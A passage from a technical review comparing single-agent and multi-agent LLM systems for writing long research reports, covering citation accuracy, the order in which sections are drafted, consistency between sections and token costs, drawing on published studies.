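| Unsupported | 12.1% | 32.0% |
| Tokens for all 13 questions | 78,000 | 491,000 |

Based on the percentages, both versions had 71 cited claims that their sources fully supported. The split version made 87 more cited claims overall, and the number of unsupported claims rose from 16 to 70. Two model judges rated its answers far better at connecting papers, although that score covers only four questions.

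This evidence is weaker than the word "preregistered" suggests, because Cochran fixed the predictions in advance for a different comparison, between the single search and a wiki that the model compiled from the papers, and added the split version later as an exploratory test. One model, GPT-5.4, scored all the claims. On a sample of 100, it agreed with one human annotator on only 69 claims and with another on 65. The sample contained no claims from the split version. Where GPT-5.4 disagreed with the annotators, it was always stricter, usually rating a claim partly supported when they rated it supported. The share of supported claims is therefore probably higher than the table shows, at least for the single search.

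Such figures are sensitive to scoring errors. The scoring software at first mistakenly cut every cited passage to 1,500 characters, and the two versions scored almost the same, with 18.9% and 19.2% of cited claims supported. The gap appeared only after Cochran rescored the claims with the full passages. It also varied by type of question. Support fell from 76.0% to 39.1% on questions that needed several papers, but rose from 36.8% to 60.9% on three questions about a single source.

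In Cochran's registered comparison, the wiki's answers connected papers better than the single search's, but they cited wiki pages that the model had written. A claim could therefore match its cited page even if the page misreported the paper, a problem that also affects map-reduce. GPT-5.4 rated 41.5% of these claims as supported and 7.1% as unsupported, but these ratings don't measure how well the claims matched the original papers. The two model judges' scores for how well whole answers kept to the sources didn't help much either, because their correlation was just 0.04, compared with 0.81 for connecting papers.

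Cochran's result and *DeepSynth-Eval*'s can both be true. *DeepSynth-Eval* measures whether a fact is right, while Cochran measures whether the cited passage supports it. A process could do better on the first measure and worse on the second if it finds more true facts but cites the wrong sources for them. The final writing step also differs, since each section in *DeepSynth-Eval* is written from notes on one topic, while Cochran's final call has to sort through passages from several searches at once.

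### What engineers thought of the reports

Nihlstrand and Lundberg's thesis is the only one of these studies in which people rated whole reports. Engineers at Volvo scored one report by a single agent, one by a multi-agent system and one by a person, each from 1 to 7. There were probably five raters, since nearly all the averages are multiples of 0.2. GPT-4o also scored the reports, using two agents that argued for high and low marks.

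| Measure | Scored by | Single agent | Multi-agent | Human author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Engineers | 1.5 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 3.5 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Usefulness | Engineers | 2.6 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| | GPT-4o | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Average of five measures | Engineers | 3.8 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| | GPT-4o | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

Both the engineers and GPT-4o rated the multi-agent report more factual than the single agent's, but slightly worse overall, partly because it repeated itself more. Each method produced only one report, so even a large difference could be due to chance. The engineers' factuality scores for the multi-agent report also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points.

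GPT-4o ranked the human report last, while the engineers ranked it first. GPT-4o checked facts against the test logbooks, but the human author had also included facts from outside them, which the engineers could recognise as correct and GPT-4o could not. The human author therefore had better sources, so the human report's lead over the generated reports is not due purely to better writing.

The two generated reports also had different inputs. The single agent received the raw logbooks and one general prompt. The multi-agent system first extracted the faults and their solutions, described the images, looked up similar faults from earlier tests and supplied a dictionary of acronyms. It then wrote the sections in order, giving each section's writer only the material for that section. As in *DeepSynth-Eval*, the extra information alone could explain the higher factuality score.

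An ablation comes closer to isolating the effect of one step, selecting the material for a section. Nihlstrand and Lundberg had Llama 3.3 70B write a single section on fuel cell problems and averaged the results over five attempts. When the model received only the relevant faults, the material supported 91% of its statements. When it received the faults for the whole report, the figure fell to 35%. But the scorer compared the text with only the fuel cell material in both cases, so a true statement about a brake fault would have counted as unsupported. The drop shows that the model strayed from the section's topic, but some of the unsupported statements may have been accurate.

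## Should sections be written in parallel, in order or all at once?

Once the research is done, a developer can turn the notes into text with separate calls that draft the sections in parallel or in order, or with one call that writes the whole document. Two groups that tried more than one of these methods seem to disagree. LangChain wrote in July 2025 that it had switched from parallel drafting to one final call because the reports were disjointed. In February 2026, *FS-Researcher* reported that one final call scored 47.63 on DeepResearch Bench, against 52.76 for drafting in order from the same notes.

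Both can be right, because LangChain compared a single final call to parallel drafting, while *FS-Researcher* compared it to sequential drafting. Both findings would hold if sequential drafting works best and parallel drafting worst. But neither reports testing all three methods, since LangChain doesn't mention sequential drafting and *FS-Researcher* has no version with parallel writers. LangChain also gives no scores, so its finding that a single call beats parallel drafting rests on the developers' own impression of their reports.

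When a model writes a whole document in a single call, it still writes section 1 before section 2, and each new word can depend on everything before it. A single call resembles sequential drafting in this respect, so "all at once" is a slightly misleading description. Only in parallel drafting does the model write later sections without access to the earlier ones. Unlike a single call, sequential drafting also provides a chance to stop between sections, reopen the relevant notes and check the text so far.

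### How FS-Researcher writes a report

FS-Researcher has two agents that share a folder. The Context Builder searches the web, saves the pages it reads and takes notes on them, linking each statement to a saved page. It also keeps a to-do list and a log, so a new session can continue from the last one.

The Report Writer then works only from this folder, without web access. It writes an outline in its first session and one section in each later session. It checks every section against a list of questions, such as whether any claim lacks a citation, and marks the section complete only if it passes. When all the sections are complete, it reviews the whole report and can reopen any section with a flaw.

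*FS-Researcher* includes three ablations, all with GPT-5. In the first, the Report Writer wrote the whole report in one go from the main experiment's notes. The second removed both agents' to-do lists, checklists and logs, and replaced the organised notes with a single flat file. The third used one agent for both research and writing.

| Version | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Following instructions | Readability | Overall |
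|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, all 100 tasks | 51.96 | 54.44 | 52.14 | 51.26 | 52.76 |
| Full system, 10 sampled tasks | 49.72 | 52.27 | 51.41 | 51.43 | 51.18 |
| Report written in one go | 47.06 | 45.64 | 50.50 | 46.46 | 47.63 |
| No control files or organised notes | 48.38 | 46.49 | 50.78 | 49.92 | 48.69 |
| One agent for research and writing | 40.90 | 37.55 | 46.30 | 44.78 | 42.41 |

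The table has two baselines because the paper is inconsistent about which tasks its ablations used. It describes them as run on 10 randomly chosen tasks but compares them with 52.76, the full system's score on all 100. On the 10 sampled tasks, the full system scored 51.18 with the same amount of research. If the ablations used those 10 tasks, writing in one go lowered the score by 3.6 points instead of 5.1, and the other two losses shrink from 4.1 to 2.5 and from 10.4 to 8.8.

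The versions rank in the same order with either baseline, and readability still drops by about five points. But the benchmark compresses differences, so the choice of baseline matters more than it may seem. With a baseline of 52.76, the judge's total for the sequential report was about 23% higher than for the version that scored 47.63. With 51.18, it was about 15% higher. The paper gives no measure of spread for the ablations, and with only 10 tasks, a single report that scored 20 points lower would lower the average by two points.

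The one-go ablation is the most useful of the three because it kept the model and the notes fixed, but it did not keep the budget fixed. The sequential writer could use as many sessions as it needed, reread the notes for each section and correct its work, while the one-go writer had a single generation. The paper credits repeated reading of the outline and notes, and the chance to plan and correct each section. The ablation therefore removed more than drafting in order. A fairer version would have let the one-go writer reread and rewrite its report until it had used as many tokens as the sequential writer.

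GPT-5's output limit can't explain the result, because the full system's reports on the 10 tasks averaged about 21,300 characters (roughly 5,300 tokens if all in English), far below what GPT-5 can write in one call. The paper does not give the length of the reports written in one go, so they may have scored lower partly because they were shorter.

The merged agent's drop is the largest and the hardest to interpret, because part of it could come from having less time to work. That agent had three sessions for everything and had to deliver a finished report at the end of each. The normal system had three sessions for research alone, followed by unlimited sessions for writing.

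Removing the control files and organised notes, while keeping both agents' budgets the same, lowered the insight score by six to eight points, depending on the baseline. The writers could still see the report so far, but had no record of which tasks were finished or what earlier reviews had found. Writing in order therefore seems to work better when each session starts with some record of the work done as well as the text.

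### Conflicting decisions

LangChain traced its disjointed reports to a problem that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had described a month earlier in its essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents". In another post, LangChain quotes the essay's central claim: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results."

Walden Yan, who wrote the essay and co-founded Cognition, explained the argument in an interview, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). Suppose a main agent has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It asks one subagent for the background and another for the bird. The first makes scenery that looks like a Mario game, and the second makes a bird that belongs in neither game. The two parts don't fit together, even though both subagents followed their instructions.

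Some of this comes from lost information, because a subagent has only what the main agent has passed to it. Yan first recommends giving every subagent a full record of what the main agent has seen and done. But subagents working in parallel still have to make small choices that the instructions left open, such as the style of the drawings, without access to the choices the others are making. He therefore recommends working in order, so that the second agent starts with a full record of what the first one did.

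However, the history grows with each step and may eventually exceed the context window. Cognition trained a separate model to select what to pass on. The growing history is less of a problem for reports, because the finished text is much shorter than the record of the searching and reading behind it.

But finished text does not record every decision. If the writer of section 3 leaves out a paper because its data look unreliable, the writer of section 8 can't learn this from section 3 and may rely on the same paper. A short note on the decision would prevent that.

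Yan bases his argument on experience with coding agents, not a controlled comparison. LangChain argues that it also applies to prose, because reading is easier to divide than writing. Some effort is wasted when two subagents read the same page, but if they write incompatible passages, someone has to reconcile them. LangChain's example is Anthropic's research product, in which subagents search in parallel and then one agent writes the report in a single call.

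The problem may be harder to notice in prose, because incompatible code often fails when someone runs it, while a report that defines the same term in two different ways still looks finished.

Cognition has since softened its position, announcing in April 2026 that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes (Cognition, 2026). Under its new rule, extra agents can "contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", so only one agent makes changes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarizes the new approach and describes a separate agent that reviews code and a stronger model that the main one can call for advice.

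A third arrangement fits the rule less well because its agents write at the same time. In Cognition's *Devin Can Now Manage a Team of Devins*, a main agent divides a large task among several others, each on its own virtual machine, then resolves any conflicts and combines the results. Cognition therefore now seems to accept parallel writing when the parts are separate enough and one agent is responsible for joining them.

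According to ZenML, Cognition has not yet worked out how one agent can report a discovery that should change what the others are doing. Parallel section writers would have the same problem if one of them found that a paper several sections rely on had been retracted.

### Twelve writers at work

Suppose the 12,000-word report is about batteries for electric cars, and a separate call drafts each of the 12 sections. Section 3, on durability, and section 7, on cost, both need the term "cycle life", the number of times a battery can be charged before it wears out. In the papers for section 3, a battery is worn out when it holds 80% of its original charge, but in those for section 7 the threshold is 70%. Section 3 might therefore list the same battery at 1,000 cycles and section 7 at 1,500.

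Each figure matches its source, so checking each section against its own papers would find no errors. But a reader who compares the sections would still draw a false conclusion. If the writer of section 7 had seen section 3, it could have explained the difference or converted the figure.

Using the same model for every section doesn't prevent such clashes. Suppose a term has two reasonable definitions, and each writer independently chooses the more common one 80% of the time. If four sections use the term, the chance that they all agree is:

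0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 0.41

With ten such terms, about six would have inconsistent definitions. The outline could define terms in advance, but only those identified as ambiguous during the planning call.

Writers may also repeat each other, because none of them knows what the others have explained. Each may explain how a lithium-ion cell works, for example. If all 12 spend 80 words on it, 11 of the explanations are repeats, which add up to 880 words, or about 7% of the report. The writers may also all leave out the basics, because each assumes that an earlier section has covered them.

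References between sections break too. Section 7 may refer to an explanation in section 3 that isn't there. Each writer may also number its tables and sources from 1, so the report ends up with several tables called Table 1.

The numbering is easy to repair. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reports with charts and images and starts the numbering at 1 in every section. A final step removes uncited sources, merges duplicates by web address and content, and renumbers everything, including the mentions in the text. A missing explanation is harder to fix because someone has to notice the gap and write new text.

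Parallel writers may also choose the same ideas. *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity* (Cui, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with several on tasks that call for many different ideas. Earlier comparisons had often given the agents different prompts, so the variety could have come from the prompts. Cui and colleagues used the same prompt conditioning for both methods, and the single agent consistently produced ideas that differed more in meaning.

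They attribute this to the information each agent has. Parallel agents often produce overlapping ideas, while a single agent can refer to its earlier answers to avoid repeating them. Asking one agent for several answers in a single call produced the most varied ideas without making the answers less logical.

The study tested lists of ideas, not long documents. Section writers have different headings and usually different papers, which should reduce the overlap. The study is most relevant to choices the outline leaves open, such as which examples to use. If many of the papers mention the same striking battery fire, several of the 12 writers may well open with it.

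### Keeping parallel drafts consistent

Developers have tried several ways to keep sections consistent. *CogGen* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps parallel writers but gives them a shared outline and a reviewer. TVIR writes sections in order, using summaries of the earlier ones. The table shows how these designs differ from the other two and which alternatives their developers tried.

| System | How it writes sections | What a writer can see of other sections | Comparison with another order |
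|---|---|---|---|
| Open Deep Research | One final call | Everything written so far | Replaced parallel drafting, without scores |
| FS-Researcher | In order | The report so far | One final call, but not parallel drafting |
| CogGen | In parallel, over several rounds | The outline of the whole report | No version that drafts in order |
| TVIR | In order | Titles, summaries and subsections of earlier sections | None in the main test |

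In CogGen, a planning agent first searches for sources and writes an outline. Writers then draft the sections in parallel, one writer per section. Each writer can search for more evidence and rearrange its own section, but can't change the overall outline. A reviewer then reads the complete draft and lists the conflicts between sections. The planner revises the outline to resolve them, and the next round begins.

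With Q for the user's request, K for the shared sources, Oₜ for the outline in round t and Cₜ for the draft, the steps are:

Cₜ = {write(s, Oₜ, K) for each section s in Oₜ}

Δₜ = review(Cₜ, Oₜ)

Oₜ₊₁ = plan(Q, Oₜ, Δₜ, K)

Δₜ is the reviewer's feedback. The system accepts a new version only if the reviewer judges it better than the last. In the battery example, the reviewer could notice the two meanings of cycle life, and the next outline could require all the writers to use the 80% threshold. Unlike with an outline fixed in advance, the planner doesn't have to foresee the clash, but the reviewer has to find it and the system has to draft again.

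Tian and colleagues chose parallel drafting partly because they expect sequential revision to go wrong. Suppose the writer of section 5 discovers something that contradicts section 1, and the system goes back to correct section 1. Sections 2 to 4 were based on the old version, so they may also need changes, which can create new conflicts with section 5. The system may keep moving between sections without finishing, a problem Tian and colleagues call contextual oscillation. They avoid it by waiting for a complete draft before resolving any conflict.

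This is an objection to correcting earlier sections before the draft is complete, which a system can avoid while still drafting in order. FS-Researcher reopens sections only after it has written all of them, so its reviewer sees the whole report, as CogGen's does.

Tian and colleagues tested a version of their system that kept the parallel writers but had no review rounds, as well as plain GPT-4.1 with a search tool. All versions used GPT-4.1. GPT-5 compared their reports with the full system's on 40 topics from the website Our World in Data. The scores below are out of 100, and 50 means equal to the full system.

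| Version | Organisation | Depth | Relevance | Average, including charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with search | 47.2 | 40.8 | 48.8 | 41.2 |
| CogGen without review rounds | 46.1 | 45.5 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Full CogGen | 49.9 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 49.9 |

The review rounds improved organisation by almost four points and depth by more than four. Without them, the parallel version had more depth than the plain model but scored 1.1 points lower on organisation. This fits LangChain's experience of parallel drafting, although such a small difference on 40 topics could be due to chance.

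The ablation does not show that parallel drafting with review beats writing in order. The nearest comparison in the paper is with WriteHere, an open-source system that breaks a writing task into smaller ones and moves forward without returning to earlier text. Both systems used the same model and search tool. CogGen averaged 49.9 and WriteHere 45.0 on the same topics, with the human-written reports as the reference.

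About four-fifths of that lead came from the two measures of how well charts and tables work with the text. On organisation, the measure most likely to show whether the sections fit together, CogGen scored 49.7 and WriteHere 49.1. The systems also differ in how they plan and search, so even the three-point gap in depth is weak evidence about the effect of writing order.

CogGen uses extra calls for its review rounds, which Tian and colleagues acknowledge as a cost.

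### Passing on summaries or the full text

TVIR's writer receives the outline and research notes for its section, and can search for more evidence if the notes are insufficient. It also receives the titles, summaries and subsection headings of the sections already written, so it can avoid repeating a topic. Passing on only summaries keeps the input short, but the writer can't look up details they leave out, such as the exact wording of a definition. In Wan and Chen's tests of long stories, repeated summarising changed facts such as a character's year of birth. This is less likely in TVIR because it doesn't keep rewriting one summary.

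Ma and colleagues tested nine systems on 100 research tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. One measure, consistency, is based on the number of factual or logical contradictions in a report. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the models in TVIR and also tested it as a commercial product with search.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with search | TVIR with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 84.0 | 76.2 |
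| Writing quality | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Depth and breadth of analysis | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Support from cited sources | 47.5 | 51.2 |
| Following instructions | 79.3 | 81.1 |

TVIR did slightly better on everything except consistency, where it scored lowest of the nine systems. With two other models, TVIR scored 80.2 and 83.0, also below Claude with search. Writing in order from summaries was not enough to make its reports unusually consistent.

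The summaries may not be the cause of the contradictions either. As Ma and colleagues describe it, the consistency score is not adjusted for length, so it may give longer reports lower scores. TVIR also gathers evidence separately for its plan, charts and text, so it has more chances to pick up conflicting figures. The main comparison does not include a version that passes on the earlier sections in full, which would show whether the summaries cause the contradictions.

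Saving tokens is a weak reason to give writers summaries instead of the full earlier sections in a report of ordinary length. In the 12-section example, each section is about 1,330 tokens. The second writer receives one earlier section, the third receives two, and so on up to 11, for a total of 66 copies, or about 88,000 tokens. The drafting calls already include more than a million tokens of papers, so the full sections add only about 8%. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price, they would cost about $0.70. Summaries of 100 words would cost about $0.07, plus the cost of the calls to write them.

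The full text still has a disadvantage, because any mistake in an early section becomes input for all the later ones. If section 2 gives a wrong figure, ten more writers may build on it. With parallel drafting, the mistake would stay in section 2 unless other writers made it independently. It therefore makes sense to check each section before starting the next, as FS-Researcher does.

### One writer with all the findings

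When a single final call writes the whole report, as in LangChain's system, no text has to be passed between writers. The call that defines cycle life in section 3 also writes section 7, so it has both that definition and the evidence that uses a different definition.

*FS-Researcher* also reports results for LangChain's system, which runs on GPT-5 too and writes its report in a single final call. That system scored 50.60 on DeepResearch Bench, 3.0 points above FS-Researcher when it wrote the report in one go, and only 2.2 points below FS-Researcher's normal method of drafting in order. The gap between drafting in order and writing all at once is therefore much smaller in this comparison than the 5.1 points in the ablation.

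| System, with GPT-5 | Overall | Readability | Effective citations | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, one final call | 50.60 | 49.72 | 22 | 34.7% |
| FS-Researcher, one go | 47.63 | 46.46 | Not reported | Not reported |
| FS-Researcher, in order | 52.76 | 51.26 | 113 | 60.0% |

LangChain's single call may have done better because of the form of its notes. The call receives the subagents' written answers, which already contain some explanation. FS-Researcher's notes are meant for an agent that writes one section at a time, opening the files it needs, so they may have been poorly suited to a single call. But the two systems also searched for their own sources, and one may have found better evidence.

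LangChain's reports were much weaker on citations. The cited page supported only about a third of the cited statements. The final call might have mismatched statements and sources, but the subagents could also have introduced the errors when they wrote up their findings. Citation scores for FS-Researcher's one-go version would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The time saved by parallel drafting depends on how long the writing takes compared with the research. On the 10 sampled tasks, FS-Researcher spent an average of 7.6 minutes gathering evidence and 6.3 minutes writing the sections in order. If parallel drafting cut the writing to one minute, the user would wait about nine minutes for a report instead of 14. Reviewing and redrafting the sections to fix conflicts between them would use up some of the time saved.

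## Do separate research agents help, or only the extra tokens they use?

In June 2025, Anthropic described a system of several research agents that far outperformed a single agent. The system also used far more tokens, and a single agent might have done as well with the same token budget. Later studies compared single agents with teams that had the same model, tools or budget. In most of these comparisons, the teams did little or no better, except on tasks that split into independent parts.

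### How Anthropic's Research system works

The company explains the design in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*. ArthurChiao (2025), in *[译] Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的(2025)*, reproduces the instructions that each agent receives. A request goes through six steps:

1. A lead agent works out what the user needs, plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window. The window held 200,000 tokens, so in a long session the agent could otherwise lose the plan.
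2. The lead agent starts several subagents at once, usually three to five. It gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on sources and tools, and the limits of its task.
3. Each subagent searches in a loop, using what it finds to choose the next search. It can make at most 20 tool calls. It then condenses its findings and returns them to the lead agent.
4. The lead agent checks the findings against the question and starts more subagents if something is missing.
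5. The lead agent writes the whole report, without citations. Its instructions forbid it to hand this step to a subagent.
6. A citation agent receives the report and the sources, and adds citations where a source directly supports a claim. It may not change the text in any other way.

As in LangChain's system, the agents split the reading but not the writing. The citation agent can't correct an unsupported claim, so the claim stays in the report without a citation.

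A lead agent that divides the research poorly wastes much of the subagents' effort. When it gave an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Early versions of the system also started 50 subagents for simple questions. Under the published instructions, the lead agent should now use one subagent for a simple question and at most 20 for a very broad one, and should "prefer fewer, more capable subagents over many overly narrow ones".

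### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic tested a team of agents with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents. On the company's own research test, the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent scored 40, the team would score about 76. Anthropic's post does not give the actual scores.

The team did especially well on questions that need many separate searches. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

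The two setups probably used very different numbers of tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. By those averages, a multi-agent system uses nearly 4 times as many tokens as a single agent.

Anthropic also analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic thinks a team of agents succeeds mostly because it uses enough tokens for the task. But this correlation doesn't show whether one agent would gain as much from the extra tokens as a team does. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget.

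The 90.2% and 80% figures both concern finding information. BrowseComp questions have short answers, and in the research test a single agent wrote the final answer in both setups. Anthropic's model judge scored research reports on factual accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and tool use, but not on organisation or style. The 15-fold figure covers the whole process, including the writing, but it measures token use, not quality.

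### One agent and a team with equal thinking budgets

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and a team of agents the same total number of thinking tokens, the ones a model writes while working out its answer. The single agent could use them all in one call, while the team had to share them. The questions required several facts, such as finding a person's birthplace and then the founder of that town.

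The paper tested five kinds of team. In the sequential one, a planner divides the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. In the other four, workers solve subtasks in parallel, play different roles, debate each other, or answer independently and let a judge choose. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Single agent | Sequential team | Best of the five teams |
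|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

The single agent had the highest average at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Its lead over the best team was 3 points at 1,000 tokens but only 0.3 at 10,000, so the choice hardly mattered at the larger budget. The budget was a maximum, and the single agent generally used less of it than the teams did.

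Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team's agents derive from C and pass on. I measures how much one thing reveals about another, and Pₑ is the lowest error rate that anyone could achieve with the information:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M)

A message from one agent to another can't contain more information about the answer than the text it is based on. If a source gives two conflicting dates and the message mentions only one, the next agent can't recover the other from the message.

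The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, which real models don't. Tran and Kiela tested the effect of this by damaging the text they gave to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the sequential team, but at 70% the team was clearly better. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to what a web search returns, the single agent stayed ahead.

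The argument also requires that the messages contain nothing from outside C. This condition often fails in research, where a subagent can bring back a page that the single agent never opened. Tran and Kiela gave their agents no search tools, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from searching more widely.

### Tasks that divide well and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did give their agents tools. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, keeping the tools, instructions and maximum total number of reasoning rounds the same. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and the software joins their results. In a centralised team, a lead agent directs the others, as in Anthropic's system. In a decentralised team, all the agents discuss the task with each other.

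The table shows the single agent's success rate and each team's change relative to it.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
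| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The centralised team raised the success rate in finance from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study the news, another the company's official filings and a third the effects on its business, before the lead agent combined their findings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the last, so dividing the work was artificial. A team might assign one agent to look up a recipe, which takes a single step, and another to check supplies that every agent could already see.

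On web search, the centralised team did no better than one agent, whereas Anthropic reported a 90.2% gain. The different budgets and questions may each explain part of the difference. Searching for one obscure answer is harder to divide among agents than compiling a list of board members.

Even this study may not have fully equalised the token budgets. Kim and colleagues describe the totals as matched, but elsewhere they report that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. If the second description is right, extra tokens may explain some of the teams' gain in finance, and the teams did worse in planning despite using more tokens.

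Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The estimate is rough because their formula explained only 37% of the variation in performance on combinations not used to fit it. Still, it suggests that a team that helped an older model may not help a newer one that already does the task well.

### More tokens do not always help

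Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent in a shared test environment called BenchAgent. All ran on GPT-4.1 with the same tools and the same step limit per agent run. But a design could run agents any number of times, so token use was not equal. The single agent could also hand web searches to a helper, so it did not always work alone.

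The main test used ten sets of problems in reasoning, coding, reading and following instructions. A separate test, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require searching, opening files and using tools.

| Design | Accuracy, ten sets | Tokens per task | Accuracy, GAIA | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,700 | 37.6% | 460,000 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 | 36.4% | 1,574,000 |
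| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 | 38.2% | 1,887,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 | 37.0% | 415,000 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 | 46.7% | 332,000 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 | 39.4% | 469,000 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 | 35.8% | 383,000 |

Only EvoAgent, which keeps revising its agents' instructions, beat the single agent across the ten sets. About two thirds of its net lead came from one set of reasoning puzzles. ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent but scored lower. In one sample of 371 maths problems, its agents changed 36 correct first answers to wrong ones and 6 wrong answers to correct ones.

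Jarvis's result on GAIA is the best sign here that a team's structure can help by itself. Jarvis plans a task and then assigns the parts to suitable agents. It solved 77 tasks to the single agent's 62, with 28% fewer tokens. But that was a single run, and when Fu and colleagues repeated the test with another model, Qwen3-32B, the single agent beat all six teams.

Two other studies found only small differences in performance. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner-executor pair on 729 tasks in business software. With Claude Opus 4.6, the single agent succeeded on 78.7% of tasks at $1.22 per task, and the pair on 78.8% at $1.41. With the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair led by 2.1 percentage points but cost 43% more. In 80 simulated shopping tasks, *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*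 (2026) found no reliable difference between a single agent (0.245 out of 1) and the best team (0.267).

### How far this applies to documents

All these studies score short answers, working software or completed tasks. None measures whether a long report is complete, well organised or consistent, so they are evidence about the research behind a document, not its writing.

Research for a broad report often resembles the finance tasks or the search for board members. A report on batteries needs facts about cost, durability, recycling and safety, and an agent can look up most of these without knowing what other agents have found. A team of agents could well find more of these facts, and sooner. Anthropic reports that running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions.

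The case for subagents is weaker if the user has already supplied the sources. A collection of 50 papers now fits in a single call. In 2025 it would not have fitted in the lead agent's context window, so subagents helped partly because each had its own.

Subagents can also lose facts they have found. Tran and Kiela examined 124 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly as a single agent but not as a sequential team. In 23 of them, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. Each question needed only one short answer, while a report may depend on hundreds of facts.

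In *FS-Researcher*, a single agent that did both the research and the writing scored lower than separate agents for each, but it also had less time to work. A better test for reports would give a single agent as many tokens as a team of agents, then have the same model write a report of the same length from each set of findings. Comparing the reports' coverage and citation accuracy would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra tokens.

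### What a team costs

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (October 2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, compared single agents with teams on 50 web applications. It used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each at medium and maximum reasoning effort. In the teams, a lead agent could run up to five subagents at once. The score is the share of each application's tests that passed.

| Model and effort | Single agent: score | Cost per app | Team: score | Cost per app |
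|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | $1.22 | 84.9% | $3.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | $4.82 | 90.4% | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | $4.08 | 91.2% | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | $23.77 | 93.2% | $122 |

The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, and only GPT-6 Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort was statistically significant. A single Claude Opus 5.5 agent scored 6.6 points higher than that team for about a dollar more. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Sol's team cut the typical time from 38 minutes to 28, while Claude's raised it from 75 minutes to 174.

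The separately built parts of a web application, like those of a report, may not fit together, but Vals AI warns that its results may not apply to other kinds of work.

Most of the extra spending was on cached input, even though it is billed at a discount. Every time a subagent calls the model, the software resends the subagent's instructions and work so far. At maximum effort, Claude's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

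### The cost of rereading in a 12-section report

Splitting the writing also leads to rereading, but on a much smaller scale. Take the 12,000-word report again, and suppose that 100 map calls have already summarised the papers. A single writing call reads all the summaries once, or about 53,000 tokens. If 12 calls write the sections in order, and each receives all the summaries and the earlier sections, they read:

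12 × 53,333 = 640,000 tokens of summaries

66 × 1,333 = 88,000 tokens of earlier sections

The total is 728,000 tokens, nearly 14 times as many as for the single call. But both methods also need the summaries, which require reading about 1,067,000 tokens of papers. Including that reading raises the total to 1,795,000 tokens, 1.6 times the single call's 1,120,000. These figures leave out planning, editing, instructions and thinking, so a full staged process would use more tokens.

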